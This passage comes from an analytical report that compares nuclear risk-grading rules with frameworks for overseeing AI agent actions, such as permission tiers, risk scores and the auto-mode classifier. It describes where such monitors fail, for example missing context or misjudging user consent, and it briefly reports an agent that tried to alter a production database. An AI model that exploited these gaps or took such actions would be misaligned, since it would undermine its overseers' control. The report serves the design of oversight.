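| Closed for maintenance | 0.0035 | 1.7 | – |
| A, B and C all fail to open | 0.004 | – | 54 |
| A and B fail to open | 0.0007 | – | 5.6 |
| A and C fail to open | 0.0006 | – | 4.9 |
| **Result for valve A** | **0.01082 (sum)** | **1.7 (highest)** | **54 (highest)** |
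| **Cut-off** | **0.005** | **2** | **20** |
| **Significant?** | **Yes** | **No** | **Yes** |

No single row has an FV above the 0.005 cut-off, but the sum is more than twice that, so an analyst who checked the failure modes one at a time would miss the valve on this measure. The valve's own RAW is only 1.7, presumably because B and C can usually do the job if A fails. Losing all three to a shared cause multiplies the risk by 54, which makes B and C significant too.

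The common-cause criterion could also catch the three air compressors in the earlier example, whose individual scores were too low, but only if the model includes a common-cause failure for the group. If it doesn't, NEI tells analysts to consider adding one.

The four rows in the table that involve a failure to open account for 0.0073 of the total FV, or about two-thirds. The strict treatment should therefore focus more on testing whether the valve opens than on testing whether it stays closed.

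### Checking the scores against other assumptions

Analysts then run several sensitivity studies on any item that scores low on all three criteria. They recalculate the scores with every human error probability at the 95th percentile of its uncertainty range, then at the 5th, and do the same for common-cause failures. They also recalculate assuming that no equipment is ever out for maintenance, and test any other assumption that reviewers of the PRA have identified as doubtful.

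Analysts need both ends of the range because one large contributor to risk can obscure the importance of others. If the model assumes that operators often make a certain mistake, accidents involving that mistake dominate the total risk, and equipment that matters in other accidents gets a low Fussell-Vesely (FV) importance. Reducing the human error probabilities raises that equipment's FV.

The same kind of masking can occur between hazards, as in the earlier earthquake example, so NEI's procedure scores each item separately for internal events (accidents that start with a failure inside the plant), fires, earthquakes, other external hazards and periods of shutdown. Analysts then calculate a weighted average, in which each hazard counts in proportion to its CDF:

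Integrated FV = (FV₁ × CDF₁ + FV₂ × CDF₂ + …) / (CDF₁ + CDF₂ + …)

Suppose internal events contribute 9 × 10⁻⁶ to CDF and fires contribute 1 × 10⁻⁶. A pump with an FV of 0.001 for internal events and 0.03 for fires has an integrated FV of (0.001 × 9 + 0.03 × 1) / 10 = 0.0039. The pump is significant for fires but not overall, and an expert panel decides which result to use.

Owners without a PRA for fires, earthquakes or another of these hazards can use a simpler screening method, but it classifies equipment more strictly. A typical earthquake screening identifies a set of equipment that can shut the plant down safely. Everything in that set is classified as significant, however unlikely the earthquake or however many backups there are, so an owner who knows less about the risk gets less relief from the requirements. For internal events, owners must have a PRA.

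### The defence-in-depth check

A safety-related item that still appears to have low safety significance must pass a check that uses no importance measures. For each design basis event that the item helps mitigate, engineers assume that the item fails, along with any identical backups that are also set to be rated low. They then count the remaining means of mitigating the event, and more must remain for events that happen more often.

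| Expected frequency of the event | Example | Minimum that must remain |
|---|---|---|
| At least once in 10 years | Reactor trip (sudden automatic shutdown) | Three trains, or two systems that each have internal backup |
| Once in 10 to 100 years | Relief valve stuck open | One train, plus one system with internal backup |
| Once in 100 to 1,000 years | Loss of one safety-related DC power supply | Two different trains |
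| Less than once in 1,000 years | Large break in a cooling pipe | One automatic system with internal backup |

NEI's example is a set of pumps that spray water onto the core of a boiling-water reactor at low pressure. After a large pipe break, a separate automatic system with at least two trains can also supply water, so the pumps pass that row. They pass the other rows because the plant has several more ways to get water into the core.

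This check depends only on a rough estimate of how often each event happens, so an error in a component's failure probability would not affect it. Engineers also ask yes-or-no questions about the containment building, such as whether the item is the only means of keeping the building intact in the long term after core damage. If any answer is yes, they classify the item as significant.

### Testing all the low-rated items together

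Because the owner will relax treatment for many items at once, analysts also raise the failure probabilities of all the low-rated items in the model together, typically by a factor of 3 to 5, and recalculate the plant's risk. The increase in risk has to stay within the limits in Regulatory Guide 1.174. If it does not, the owner may have to lower the FV cut-off, for example to 0.0025, and move some items back to the significant class.

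If three compressors back each other up and each becomes three times as likely to fail, the probability that all three fail independently rises by a factor of 27.

NEI considers it extremely unlikely that a whole population of equipment would deteriorate this much, because the plant would see more failures and act long before then. This argument is reasonable for common faults but weaker for rare ones. Suppose a plant has 50 valves that each fail once in 1,000 attempts, and it tests each valve four times a year. It should expect 0.2 failures a year. If the failure rate triples, it should expect 0.6, and staff might need several years to notice the difference. NEI had suggested that owners need not evaluate a bad trend until the expected number of failures in a group had doubled. When the NRC endorsed the procedure, it warned that this might not be practical for items that rarely fail.

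The choice of factor is another weak point. NEI says the factor must be large enough for the monitoring programme to detect but must not push the risk above the limits. An owner whose plant fails the test with a factor of 5 might be tempted to use 3.

The NRC also noted that the test cannot cover common-cause failures that affect different systems, such as a bad batch of parts that a plant installs in several places. PRAs usually leave these failures out, so multiplying the probabilities in the model does not account for them. The NRC relies instead on owners to detect and correct such problems as they appear.

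### The panel and the burden of proof

A panel of at least five experts from the plant makes the final decision. Together they must cover plant operation, design engineering, systems engineering, safety analysis and PRA. The panel aims for consensus, but a simple majority is enough. Its members receive training in the limits of the plant's risk model.

The panel can raise any item to the significant class. Its power to lower one depends on why the item was there.

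| Reason for the significant rating | Can the panel lower it? |
|---|---|
| The PRA for internal events | No |
| A screening method used in place of a PRA | No |
| The defence-in-depth check | No |
| A PRA for another hazard, where the integrated score is low | Yes |
| A sensitivity study only | Yes |

If the panel thinks the model has misrepresented an item, it can send the item back for a new evaluation but cannot overrule the result. This partly addresses Apostolakis's concern about relying on expert panels, since the panel here mostly acts as an extra safeguard.

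Other parts of the procedure also favour strict treatment. A safety-related item stays in RISC-1 unless somebody documents a basis for moving it to RISC-3. An item that nobody has rated keeps its existing treatment. A component that also serves a second system can't be reclassified until the owner has rated that system too. An item gets a low rating only if the risk analysis, the defence-in-depth check and the panel all support it.

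Grading requirements this way takes a lot of work. The NRC estimated from pilot projects that a working group of three would spend about two weeks preparing the material for a system, and that the panel would need an average of three days to review it. An association of plants with Westinghouse reactors estimated that grading 12 systems at a plant with one reactor would cost $2.4 million in total and save $1.1 million a year.

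### What the risk model must prove

The rule requires a PRA that covers, at a minimum, severe accidents from internal events at full power. The PRA must represent the plant as built and currently run. Outside experts must peer-review the PRA against a standard that the NRC endorses, and the owner must send the NRC the results. For each significant finding, NEI gives the owner three options: correct the model, run a sensitivity study on the disputed point, or justify the original choice.

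When the NRC endorsed the procedure in 2006, it had accepted PRA standards only for internal events at full power. Plant owners who used a PRA for fires, earthquakes or shutdown had to explain why the PRA was good enough.

The NRC approves an owner's rating process once, by amending the plant's licence, and does not approve each rating. It had considered requiring no advance approval and specifying the method in detail in the regulation instead, but dropped the idea partly because its staff would still have had to examine some aspects of each PRA.

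After approval, the owner must review changes to the plant and recent operating experience at least once every two refuelling outages, and update the PRA and the ratings where necessary. If a low-rated item turns out to be capable of stopping a significant function, NEI's procedure calls for an immediate review.

### Severe consequences with a small share of the risk

Pipes, tanks and valve bodies hold water or steam under pressure, and they seldom break. They are harder to model in a PRA than pumps are, so plant owners rate them by a separate method. The versions of this method that the NRC had approved rated them only by the consequences of a break. A pipe was significant if the probability of core damage after it broke (the conditional core damage probability) was above 10⁻⁴, however unlikely the break was.

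The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the industry's research body, proposed a method that also considered how often pipes break. The NRC's staff objected in January 2025, and EPRI's *Submittal of Responses to the US NRC's Request for Additional Information* (2025) sets out the exchange. The staff read the method as allowing a low rating for a pipe whose rupture would make core damage certain, if the expected rupture frequency was as low as 10⁻⁸ per year. They had also found plant areas where flooding would lead to core damage with a probability above 10⁻³, but where the equipment would still be rated low.

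The staff's strongest point was that once a pipe was rated low, its owner could repair it with lower-quality materials whose failure probability nobody knows. The estimate that justified the low rating might then no longer be accurate.

EPRI replied in April 2025 that a severe consequence is not the same as a high risk, and that ignoring frequency means treating equipment that hardly affects safety too strictly. It noted that owners usually replace parts like for like and must still meet the plant's design requirements. But it also made a concession by adding a second limit to its proposal. Under the revised version, a pipe is significant if it contributes more than 10⁻⁶ per year to core damage frequency, or if its conditional core damage probability is above 10⁻². The second limit is still 100 times looser than the old one.

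Whether that is safe depends on how wrong the frequency estimate could be. Take a pipe with a conditional core damage probability of 0.005, which is below EPRI's new limit. If it is expected to rupture once in a million years, it contributes 5 × 10⁻⁹ to CDF, and the true rupture rate could be 200 times the estimate before the pipe reached the 10⁻⁶ limit. If it is expected to rupture once in 10,000 years, it contributes 5 × 10⁻⁷, and a repair that tripled the rupture rate would put it over the limit. An agent action that almost never goes wrong but would be disastrous if it did poses the same problem, because the check that a company removes may be part of why the action so rarely goes wrong.

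### The 2026 proposal

The NRC may soon offer a more direct route to graded requirements. In July 2026 it proposed a large revision of its reactor regulations in response to a May 2025 executive order to revise its rules wholesale. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said in its announcement (2026) that the proposal "strips out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism".

The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* proposes a new quality assurance appendix, Appendix T, which applicants who meet certain conditions could choose in place of Appendix B. Appendix T would explicitly direct them to match quality assurance to each item's contribution to safety and risk, and it would end NRC oversight of some suppliers. Under 10 CFR 50.69, by contrast, an owner starts with the full requirements and has to justify each reduction. The proposal would also let owners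 use calculated risk figures to show that a change to a plant raises risk no more than minimally, which is one of the tests for making a change without the NRC's prior approval.

The public could comment until 31 August, according to Nuclear News in *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026). The proposal was not yet final on 22 October 2026, when the NRC completed a separate rule on using test data from government reactor projects. *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing Using DOE and DOW Reactor Test* (2026) calls that rule the first major change to reactor regulations that the NRC had finalized under the executive order.

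## How nuclear plants limit the risk of temporary changes

The risk of taking a component apart in a given week depends on what else is out of service, how long the job will take and conditions such as an approaching storm. The component's safety class, which determines how carefully the plant's owner must buy and test it, doesn't account for these temporary conditions. Another regulation, the Maintenance Rule (10 CFR 50.65), covers them. The NRC published the rule in 1991 and later added paragraph (a)(4), which took effect in November 2000. This paragraph requires the owner, before any maintenance work, including tests, to "assess and manage the increase in risk" that the work may cause.

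The NRC's *Technical Basis for Maintenance Risk Assessment and Risk Management Significance Determination Process* (2026) says the paragraph neither prohibits nor explicitly discourages taking on risk. Owners have good reasons to accept some. Weglian (2026) explains in *Configuration Risk Management*, an EPRI tutorial, that repairs made while the reactor runs shorten refuelling outages, so the plant sells more electricity. Some equipment is also safer to work on at full power, because the plant needs it most when shut down.

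### Grading operations instead of equipment

The earlier pipe-break example, with its two pumps and shared valve, shows why a fixed rating is not enough. With everything available, core damage frequency (CDF) from the pipe break was 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ per reactor-year. If pump A is out for planned maintenance, only pump B remains and CDF rises to 0.001 × (0.001 + 0.02) × 0.1 = 2.1 × 10⁻⁶. If both pumps are out, injection cannot work and CDF is 0.001 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴. Servicing both pumps on the same day therefore adds about 25 times as much risk as servicing them on consecutive days, although the work is the same and neither pump changes class. The risk of an agent's action can also change with conditions. For example, deleting a database table causes a much larger loss when the backups aren't working.

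The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Industry Guideline for Monitoring the Effectiveness of Maintenance at Nuclear Power Plants* (2015) describes how owners can comply. If only one item is out of service, for no longer than planned, the time limits in the plant's licence usually give enough protection. Staff then need only check for unusual conditions such as severe weather or an unstable power grid. If several items are out of service at once, staff must assess the combination. They consider how many backups remain, whether those backups have been having problems, the likelihood of an accident that would require them, and whether the work could cause one.

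The assessment must not delay urgent repairs. If the crew restores broken equipment before anyone has assessed the risk, the plant does not have to assess it afterwards.

### Risk monitors

Plants make most of these calculations with a risk monitor, software that recalculates the PRA for the plant's current configuration. When somebody marks a pump as out of service, the software sets that pump's failure in the fault tree to "true" and calculates the new CDF. It can also change other inputs, such as the chance of losing outside power during a storm. Planners run future schedules through the monitor and reschedule jobs that would be dangerous to do at the same time. Operators use it during the week to account for breakdowns and delays.

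Weglian notes that a monitor can also rank equipment by importance for the current configuration. It shows which out-of-service item would reduce risk most if restored, and which working item would raise risk most if it failed. These rankings can differ a lot from those in the ordinary PRA. In the pump example, losing pump B normally multiplies the risk by 15, but by 48 when pump A is already out. Staff might then keep other work out of pump B's room until pump A is back.

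### The incremental-risk formula

A high CDF matters less if it lasts an hour than if it lasts a month. Owners therefore calculate the incremental core damage probability (ICDP), the extra probability of core damage that a temporary change adds:

ICDP = (CDF during the change − CDF with everything available) × duration in hours / 8,760

The added probability of core damage is the increase in yearly core damage frequency (CDF) multiplied by the fraction of a year the repair lasts. Suppose a repair raises CDF from 0.00001 to 0.00011 per year, an increase of 0.0001. If the repair takes 72 of the year's 8,760 hours, it adds 0.0001 × 72 / 8,760 = 8.2 × 10⁻⁷, or about 8 in ten million. A 7-day repair adds about 2 in a million. The added probability would reach 1 in 100,000 after 876 hours, or 36.5 days.

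Many plants assign the result to a colour band. The table gives typical limits from Weglian and shows when the example repair would enter each band.

| Colour | ICDP | What staff do | Example repair enters after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Up to 10⁻⁶ | Use normal work controls | 0 days |
| Yellow | 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁶ | Pay more attention to risk and take some risk management actions | 3.65 days |
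| Orange | 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | Take more risk management actions | 18.25 days |
| Red | Above 10⁻⁵ | Never enter voluntarily; control risk closely until it falls or the plant shuts down | 36.5 days |

The Nuclear Energy Institute uses the same outer limits but has a single band between them. Its limits for the probability of a large early release of radioactive material are ten times lower. Above 10⁻⁵, according to the NRC, most plants' procedures forbid the work or allow it only under strict conditions, which typically include the plant manager's written permission.

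A limit on ICDP alone would allow very dangerous configurations if they were short. Raising CDF by 0.01 per year for eight hours gives an ICDP of 9 × 10⁻⁶, which is below the red threshold. Under the industry guideline, owners should therefore also think carefully before entering any configuration with a CDF above 10⁻³ per year, and should do so only very briefly and with a clear understanding of what causes the risk.

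### What the precautions achieve

Risk management actions are the precautions that staff take when a job takes risk out of the green band. Some make people more aware of the risk, such as briefing the crew or getting a manager's approval. Others shorten the job, such as laying out the parts in advance, practising on a mock-up or working around the clock. A third group limits the increase in risk, such as keeping cranes away from the switchyard or arranging another way to cool the core.

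According to both the industry guideline and the NRC's manual, the benefit of these actions usually can't be quantified. When NRC inspectors need a number, they follow a convention. If the owner effectively carried out actions from one or two categories, inspectors credit it with reducing the risk by half an order of magnitude, a factor of about 3. For three or more categories, the credit is a factor of 10. This convention saves inspectors a long analysis, but it is not evidence that a manager's approval, or any other action on the list, reduces the chance of an accident by that much.

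### Instantaneous and cumulative thresholds

Some plants set their colours by the CDF at each moment, regardless of how long the change lasts. The simplest version uses multiples of the baseline, such as yellow at 2 times, orange at 10 and red at 20. The example repair raises CDF to 11 times the baseline, so it is orange from the start.

This version penalises safety improvements. Suppose the owner improves the plant and halves its baseline CDF to 0.000005, but the repair still adds 0.0001. CDF during the repair is now 0.000105, slightly lower than before the improvement, but that is 21 times the new baseline, so the repair is now rated red. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had objected to importance ratios for similar reasons.

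One fix is to derive the threshold from a cumulative limit. Weglian suggests, for example, setting yellow at the increase that would produce an ICDP of 10⁻⁶ in seven days, which is about 5.2 × 10⁻⁵ per year at any plant. Yellow is then 6.2 times the original baseline and 11.4 times the improved one, so a safer plant no longer reaches it after a smaller increase in risk.

Most American plant owners are moving to cumulative thresholds, which some NRC programmes require. Plants have to reset the cumulative total at some point, or every plant would eventually reach the red level. Some reset it each week, and others when the risk has fallen close to the baseline.

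Resetting the total can hide a large cumulative risk. A plant that added 9 × 10⁻⁷ every week and reset the total each time would stay green all year, but its maintenance would add 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ in total, almost five times the example plant's baseline risk. The Nuclear Energy Institute recommends that owners consider reviewing their total risk if they routinely cross the action thresholds, but this plant would never cross them. The rest of the Maintenance Rule gives some protection, because owners must also monitor equipment against performance goals, which can include limits on time out of service. An agent that takes thousands of small actions would raise the same problem, so a company might need to limit the agent's cumulative risk.

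### Extending repair deadlines

A plant's licence includes technical specifications, which list the equipment that must work while the reactor runs. If an item fails, the owner must restore it within a fixed period called the completion time. The NRC's *Final Revised Model Safety Evaluation*, a template for approving changes to these deadlines, gives an example with a limit of seven days. If the owner misses it, they must shut the reactor down within 6 hours and reach a cold shutdown within 36 hours.

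Owners can apply to add a risk-informed completion time programme to their licence. Once the NRC has approved the programme, they can extend a deadline without asking again. The new deadline is the point at which ICDP would reach 10⁻⁵, but never more than 30 days after the failure. The NRC calls the original deadline the front stop and the 30-day limit the backstop. In the example, ICDP would reach 10⁻⁵ after 36.5 days, so the backstop applies.

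The 30-day backstop matters even more for equipment that seems unimportant. If losing an item raised CDF by only 10⁻⁶ per year, the calculation alone would let the owner leave it broken for ten years. The backstop also reduces the added risk when an estimate is too low. If the example repair raised CDF by ten times the calculated amount, 30 days would add 8.2 × 10⁻⁵ to the probability of core damage, which is far over the 10⁻⁵ limit but less than the 10⁻⁴ that the full 36.5 days would add.

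Owners must recalculate the deadline before making a planned change to plant conditions. After an unplanned change, they must do so within 12 hours or the original completion time, whichever is shorter. Suppose a second item fails on day 10 of the example repair, raising CDF to 0.0004 above its normal level. The first ten days have used 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ of the 10⁻⁵ limit. The remaining 7.3 × 10⁻⁶ will last 6.6 days, so the deadline moves from day 30 to about day 17.

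An owner cannot use the programme, however low the calculated risk, if a system can no longer do its job, for example because both trains of a two-train system have failed. If an item breaks unexpectedly and the owner has not established by the front stop whether its backups share the fault, the owner must allow for common-cause failure by either raising its probability in the calculation or taking extra steps. Those steps must protect the backups and, where practicable, make accidents that need them less likely.

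Precautions have to start earlier, when ICDP reaches 10⁻⁶. The NRC pointed out that a draft of the method let owners wait until that moment, which would be three days into a 30-day extension. Under the approved method, an owner who expects planned work to cross the threshold must act at the earliest appropriate time. A version of the industry's draft held by the NRC also included a running total of the risk from extended deadlines. This total makes it harder for an owner to build up a large risk through many extensions that each look small.

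### The risk deficit

Since paragraph (a)(4) allows owners to take risks, inspectors need a way to judge an owner who took one unknowingly. The NRC uses the risk deficit, which is the correct ICDP minus the one the owner calculated. If the owner made no assessment, the deficit is the entire correct ICDP. When the correct ICDP is at least ten times the 10⁻⁶ threshold, inspectors also subtract 10⁻⁶, because owners don't normally have to take precautions below that level.

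| Risk deficit (core damage) | Rating of the owner's mistake |
|---|---|
| Below 10⁻⁷ | Minor |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | Green |
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | White |
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | Yellow |
| Above 10⁻⁴ | Red |

These colours rate the mistake, so they do not match the colours on a risk monitor. In an invented case from the NRC's manual, an owner plans a 100-hour job and calculates an ICDP of 1.0 × 10⁻⁵. The inspector finds that the owner overlooked work on a backup battery, maintenance in the switchyard and contractors using cranes nearby. The job also overran by 18 hours. The correct ICDP is 8.2 × 10⁻⁵, so the deficit is 8.2 × 10⁻⁵ − 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ − 0.1 × 10⁻⁵ = 7.1 × 10⁻⁵. The owner took none of the recognised precautions and gets a Yellow rating.

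The NRC reasons that a bad estimate may add little risk directly, but an owner who does not know about a danger will not take precautions or hurry to finish the job. The measure also gives owners a reason to estimate risk cautiously, since only underestimates count against them. However, inspectors can find a deficit only if their estimate is better than the owner's. If both models leave out the same failure, the calculated deficit is zero.

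The credit for precautions can also change the rating. In another invented case, an owner correctly calculates an ICDP of 4.1 × 10⁻⁶, carries out two of the required categories of precaution and skips a third. Two categories should reduce the ICDP by a factor of about 3, to 1.3 × 10⁻⁶, which is still above the 10⁻⁶ threshold. But the manual's answer is a Green rating, based on a count of "3 or more" individual actions. Inspectors who counted categories instead might well give a harsher rating.

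### When plants do without numbers

The NRC expects most owners to calculate risk when the reactor is running, but not necessarily when it is shut down. Many owners also lack good models for earthquakes, fires or large early releases. In these cases they can use a qualitative assessment. The NRC normally judges mistakes in that assessment by qualitative criteria, unless its own staff have adequate figures.

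During a shutdown, staff check whether the plant can still remove heat from the fuel, keep enough water around it, supply electricity, prevent an unwanted nuclear reaction and close the containment building. A risk monitor can make these checks with a decision tree that converts the number of working trains (redundant sets of equipment) into a colour. To use the Nuclear Energy Institute's table for fires, staff need only the number of remaining ways to prevent core damage and the length of the job.

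| Ways left to prevent core damage | Under 3 days | 3 to 30 days | Over 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | Normal controls | Normal controls | Risk management actions |
| None | Normal controls | Risk management actions | Avoid |

Staff can use this table without estimating a probability, but its rules still depend on how likely a fire is. A two-day job gets normal controls even if it leaves no way to prevent core damage in a fire, presumably because a serious fire is very unlikely in that time. The same rule would be unsafe for a hazard that occurred every week.

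## How agent actions are sorted for oversight today

Most methods for sorting agent actions, like the nuclear industry's table for fires, categorize an action by features that are easy to check, without calculating how much risk it adds. A few newer methods do some calculation, and one from July 2026 comes fairly close to a PRA for a single chain of failures.

One hard case helps to compare them. A shop's programmer asks an agent to clear out old data, and the agent issues a command that deletes every row of the `orders` table. The shop loses nothing if the agent is connected to a test database that staff rebuild every night, but it loses its order records if the agent is connected to the live database. The command is the same in both cases because a setting elsewhere determines which database it reaches.

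### Fixed tiers

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) proposes tiers of oversight for agents that manage Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many servers. The tier depends on the kind of tool and the environment.

| Kind of tool | Development | Staging (a rehearsal copy) | Production (the live system) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe: read data | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
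| Propose: draft a change | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a person reviews the draft |
| Act: make a change | Automatic | Notify | Approval |
| Destroy: delete something | Approval | Approval | Denied |

The rows are ordered roughly by how hard an action is to reverse, and the columns by how many people it could affect. The last cell is stricter than an approval gate because no reviewer can approve the deletion.

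The software also checks each call's arguments, since the same tool can scale a service up to ten copies or shut it down by scaling it to zero. An approval covers one exact call and then expires, so the agent can't reuse it. The agent can also make only a limited number of changes in a given period.

The table handles the deletion well if the software can identify which environment the command will reach. The sample policy treats names that begin with "prod-" as production and denies any call that no rule covers. That default is safe, but it also blocks changes in development that the table would allow, so the operator has to add a rule. If the new rule allows changes everywhere except "prod-", it also allows them on a live system called "checkout", so it is safer to allow changes only where the name begins with "dev-".

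The framework is untested, and Podala Narasimha accepts that a policy cannot judge whether a permitted action is wise. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe a more general version in which software first blocks any action that matches a deny rule, then allows any that matches an allow rule, and sends the rest to a person. An action that nobody has classified is therefore treated strictly, as an unrated component is under 10 CFR 50.69. Huang and Zhou warn that very coarse categories block safe actions and that very fine ones are hard to maintain.

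### Weighted scores

Satta Chiris and Mishra (2025), in *AURA*, replace the categories with a score from 0 to 100. A language model, with corrections from people, rates the action from 0 to 1 on several dimensions, such as privacy and reversibility. The score is a weighted average:

Score = 100 × Σ uₐ (Σ pₐ꜀ sₐ꜀) / Σ uₐ

Here sₐ꜀ is the rating on dimension a in context c, pₐ꜀ is the weight of that context within the dimension, and uₐ is the weight of the dimension. The context weights for each dimension add up to 1. Under the sample thresholds, the agent can go ahead if the score is below 30, needs some safeguard from 30 to 60, and must ask a person above 60. In the published example, submitting a sign-up form on an untrusted website scores 58, so the agent first pauses to confirm the email address and verify the user.

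The next table applies the formula to the deletion, with made-up ratings, a single context and equal weights.

| Dimension | Test database | Live database |
|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | 0 | 1.0 |
| Cascading impact | 0 | 1.0 |
| Consent | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Autonomy | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Privacy | 0 | 0 |
| **Score** | **10** | **50** |

AURA scores the two cases differently, but the live deletion still falls in the middle band because three low risk ratings dilute two very high ones. The framework also calculates the standard deviation, which measures how unevenly the risk is spread. Here it is 0.42, close to the maximum of 0.5, so a company could require human approval for any action with such a high figure.

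To save time, AURA reuses a score from its memory when a new action exactly matches an old one. If the action's description doesn't specify the database, the live deletion could get the test deletion's score of 10.

### A model that judges each action

Claude Code's auto mode uses a second AI model, called a classifier, in place of a human approver. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans now start in this mode by default, while those on Enterprise plans start with manual approval.

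Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system in which read-only tools run without a check. Edits inside the project folder also run unchecked, because programmers can review them through version control. A classifier checks nearly everything else, including shell commands and web requests. Its first stage gives a quick yes or no and errs toward blocking. A second stage reasons at length only about actions the first stage flags.

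The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which could mislead it into a bad decision, or the results that tools return, which could contain hostile instructions from a web page or file.

Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* sets out the rules' order of priority. Ordinary software rules come first and can block a call or force a prompt to the user. Within the classifier, "hard" denials apply whatever the user wants, while a listed exception or a specific request from the user overrides a "soft" denial. For example, a user authorises the agent to overwrite the shared code history by asking for that specifically, but not by asking it to "clean up the repo".

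After a denial, the agent looks for a safer approach. After three denials in a row or 20 in a session, it stops and a person takes over. If the agent is running unattended, the process ends instead.

The classifier can often tell the two deletions apart from context. The user may have mentioned the test database, and by default the classifier treats any host with "prod" or "production" in its name as sensitive. Operators can also list sensitive systems by name. But if the only evidence that the connection is live is in the output of an earlier command, the classifier doesn't receive it. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that the classifier may allow a risky action without such context. The company's incident log already includes an agent that tried to change the structure of a production database.

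In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it.

### Rules and learned probabilities

Other systems rely mainly on explicit rules. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) checks each call against 170 rules and returns one of four verdicts: allow, warn, block or review. It also looks for seven dangerous sequences, such as reading a password file, encoding it and sending it to an outside address. Such a sequence resembles a cut set because each step might be harmless alone, although AgentTrust assigns it no probability. On 300 test scenarios, AgentTrust gave the right verdict in 95.0% but the right risk level in only 73.7%, so a system can make mostly good decisions with rather poor estimates of risk.

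*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025; earlier called Pro2Guard) estimates the probability that an agent will stay safe. Experts first choose true-or-false statements about the situation, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen". Each combination of answers is a state, and the experts label some states unsafe. Software then counts how often the agent moved from one state to another in recorded runs. In one example, an agent in the kitchen with the stove off turned it on next in 31 of 184 cases, or 16.8%.

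These figures form a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. While the agent works, the software calculates the agent's chance of never reaching an unsafe state and intervenes if that chance falls below a threshold. In household tasks, prompting the agent to reconsider reduced unsafe behaviour by 65%, and the agent still completed 80% as many tasks as it did without monitoring. The strictest setting, which halted the agent instead, reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, but the agent completed fewer tasks than it did with prompting.

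The software adds a small constant to the count of every move that the experts consider possible, so that moves absent from the recorded runs don't get a probability of zero. Suppose there are 184 observations and three possible next states, one of which the agent has never entered. Adding 1 to each count gives that state a probability of 1/187, or about 0.5%. Adding 0.1 instead gives about 0.05%, so the estimate for a harm that nobody has seen depends mostly on the choice of constant.

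ProbGuard can distinguish a deletion on a test database from one on the live database only if an expert has included a statement such as "the agent is connected to the live database". Otherwise both deletions lead to the same state. If 99 of 100 recorded deletions were on test databases, the model would assign every deletion a 1% chance of disaster, which is far too high for the test database and far too low for the live one.

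### The proposal closest to PRA

*From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues, 2026) starts with how a failure spreads, as a PRA does. It divides a system into seven layers: physical equipment, sensors, data, computing, actuators (the parts that carry out actions), the outside environment and timing. Each layer can fail in five ways, including corruption, delay and omission. A failure path is a sequence of these failures. In the paper's banking example, a corrupted loan document distorts the agent's decision, the review comes late, and the error spreads into outside systems.

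Each path gets a risk score:

R = F × Rᵢ × E × S × A / K

F is how often the threat occurs, Rᵢ is how easily it can reach the system, and E is how feasible it is to exploit. S is the severity of the final outcome and A is how far the impact spreads. K measures how well the controls work.

K is the probability of catastrophe within a set time without the controls, divided by the probability with them. A K of 2 means the controls halve the probability. K is calculated from a Markov chain whose states include compromised, detected, contained, recovered and catastrophic.

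The paper applies the formula to a warehouse robot that might hit something and to the bank agent. Both cases cover 0.75 seconds. The third and fourth rows below follow from the published figures.

| | Warehouse robot | Bank agent |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe with controls | 0.506 | 0.223 |
| K | 1.527 | 1.339 |
| Probability without controls | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| S × A | 2,970,000 | 1,125,000 |
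| Risk score | 2,563,283 | 966,412 |
| 95th percentile of simulated scores | 6,766,279 | 2,348,066 |

The robot's score is 2.65 times the bank agent's, and its severity times spread (S × A) is 2.64 times as large. The other factors almost cancel out, so nearly all of the difference comes from these two assigned values. The Markov chain, the most sophisticated part of the method, hardly affects this comparison.

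K also leaves out the absolute level of danger. Controls that cut the probability of catastrophe from 0.8 to 0.4 have the same K as controls that cut it from 0.0008 to 0.0004. Analysts have to account for that difference through another factor, probably E. Ratios caused a similar problem for the nuclear importance measures.

Karim and colleagues ran 5,000 simulations of each case with varying inputs, and the robot remained riskier than the bank agent. When they weakened the controls one at a time, weaker detection and weaker response raised the robot's score most, while the bank agent's score depended mainly on detection. This is probably the most useful result because it shows which control to improve first, much as an importance measure would.

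None of these tests compared a score with real failures. The paper describes the scores as uncalibrated and suitable only for comparison. It also proves that any valid path gets a well-defined score under stated assumptions, but this does not show that the score is accurate.

The final score includes a penalty for time spent in degraded states that nobody can observe. The penalty is negligible for the bank's paperwork, which was simulated over only 0.75 seconds, but it was the largest part of the score in separate runs that covered a 12-hour hospital shift.

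An analyst could represent the two deletions as paths that differ only in severity. If losing the test data had a severity of 10 and losing the live data 900,000, the second path would score 90,000 times higher. But other software would have to identify which path a particular command was on.

### What law and guidance ask

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems. They must be able to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure, and to disregard, override or reverse its output. The article does not include a test for deciding which tool calls must wait for approval. A stop button would be too late for a deletion that takes less than a second, so a company would need backups to reverse it.

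The EU AI Act classifies systems as high-risk mainly by their purpose. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) classify an agent that screens job applicants as high-risk, but not an ordinary customer-service agent that issues refunds. The same deletion command could therefore fall under Article 14's human oversight requirement in a recruitment system but not in a customer-service one. The Act does not define "agent", and Nannini and colleagues report that the EU's AI Office had issued no guidance specific to agents by early 2026.

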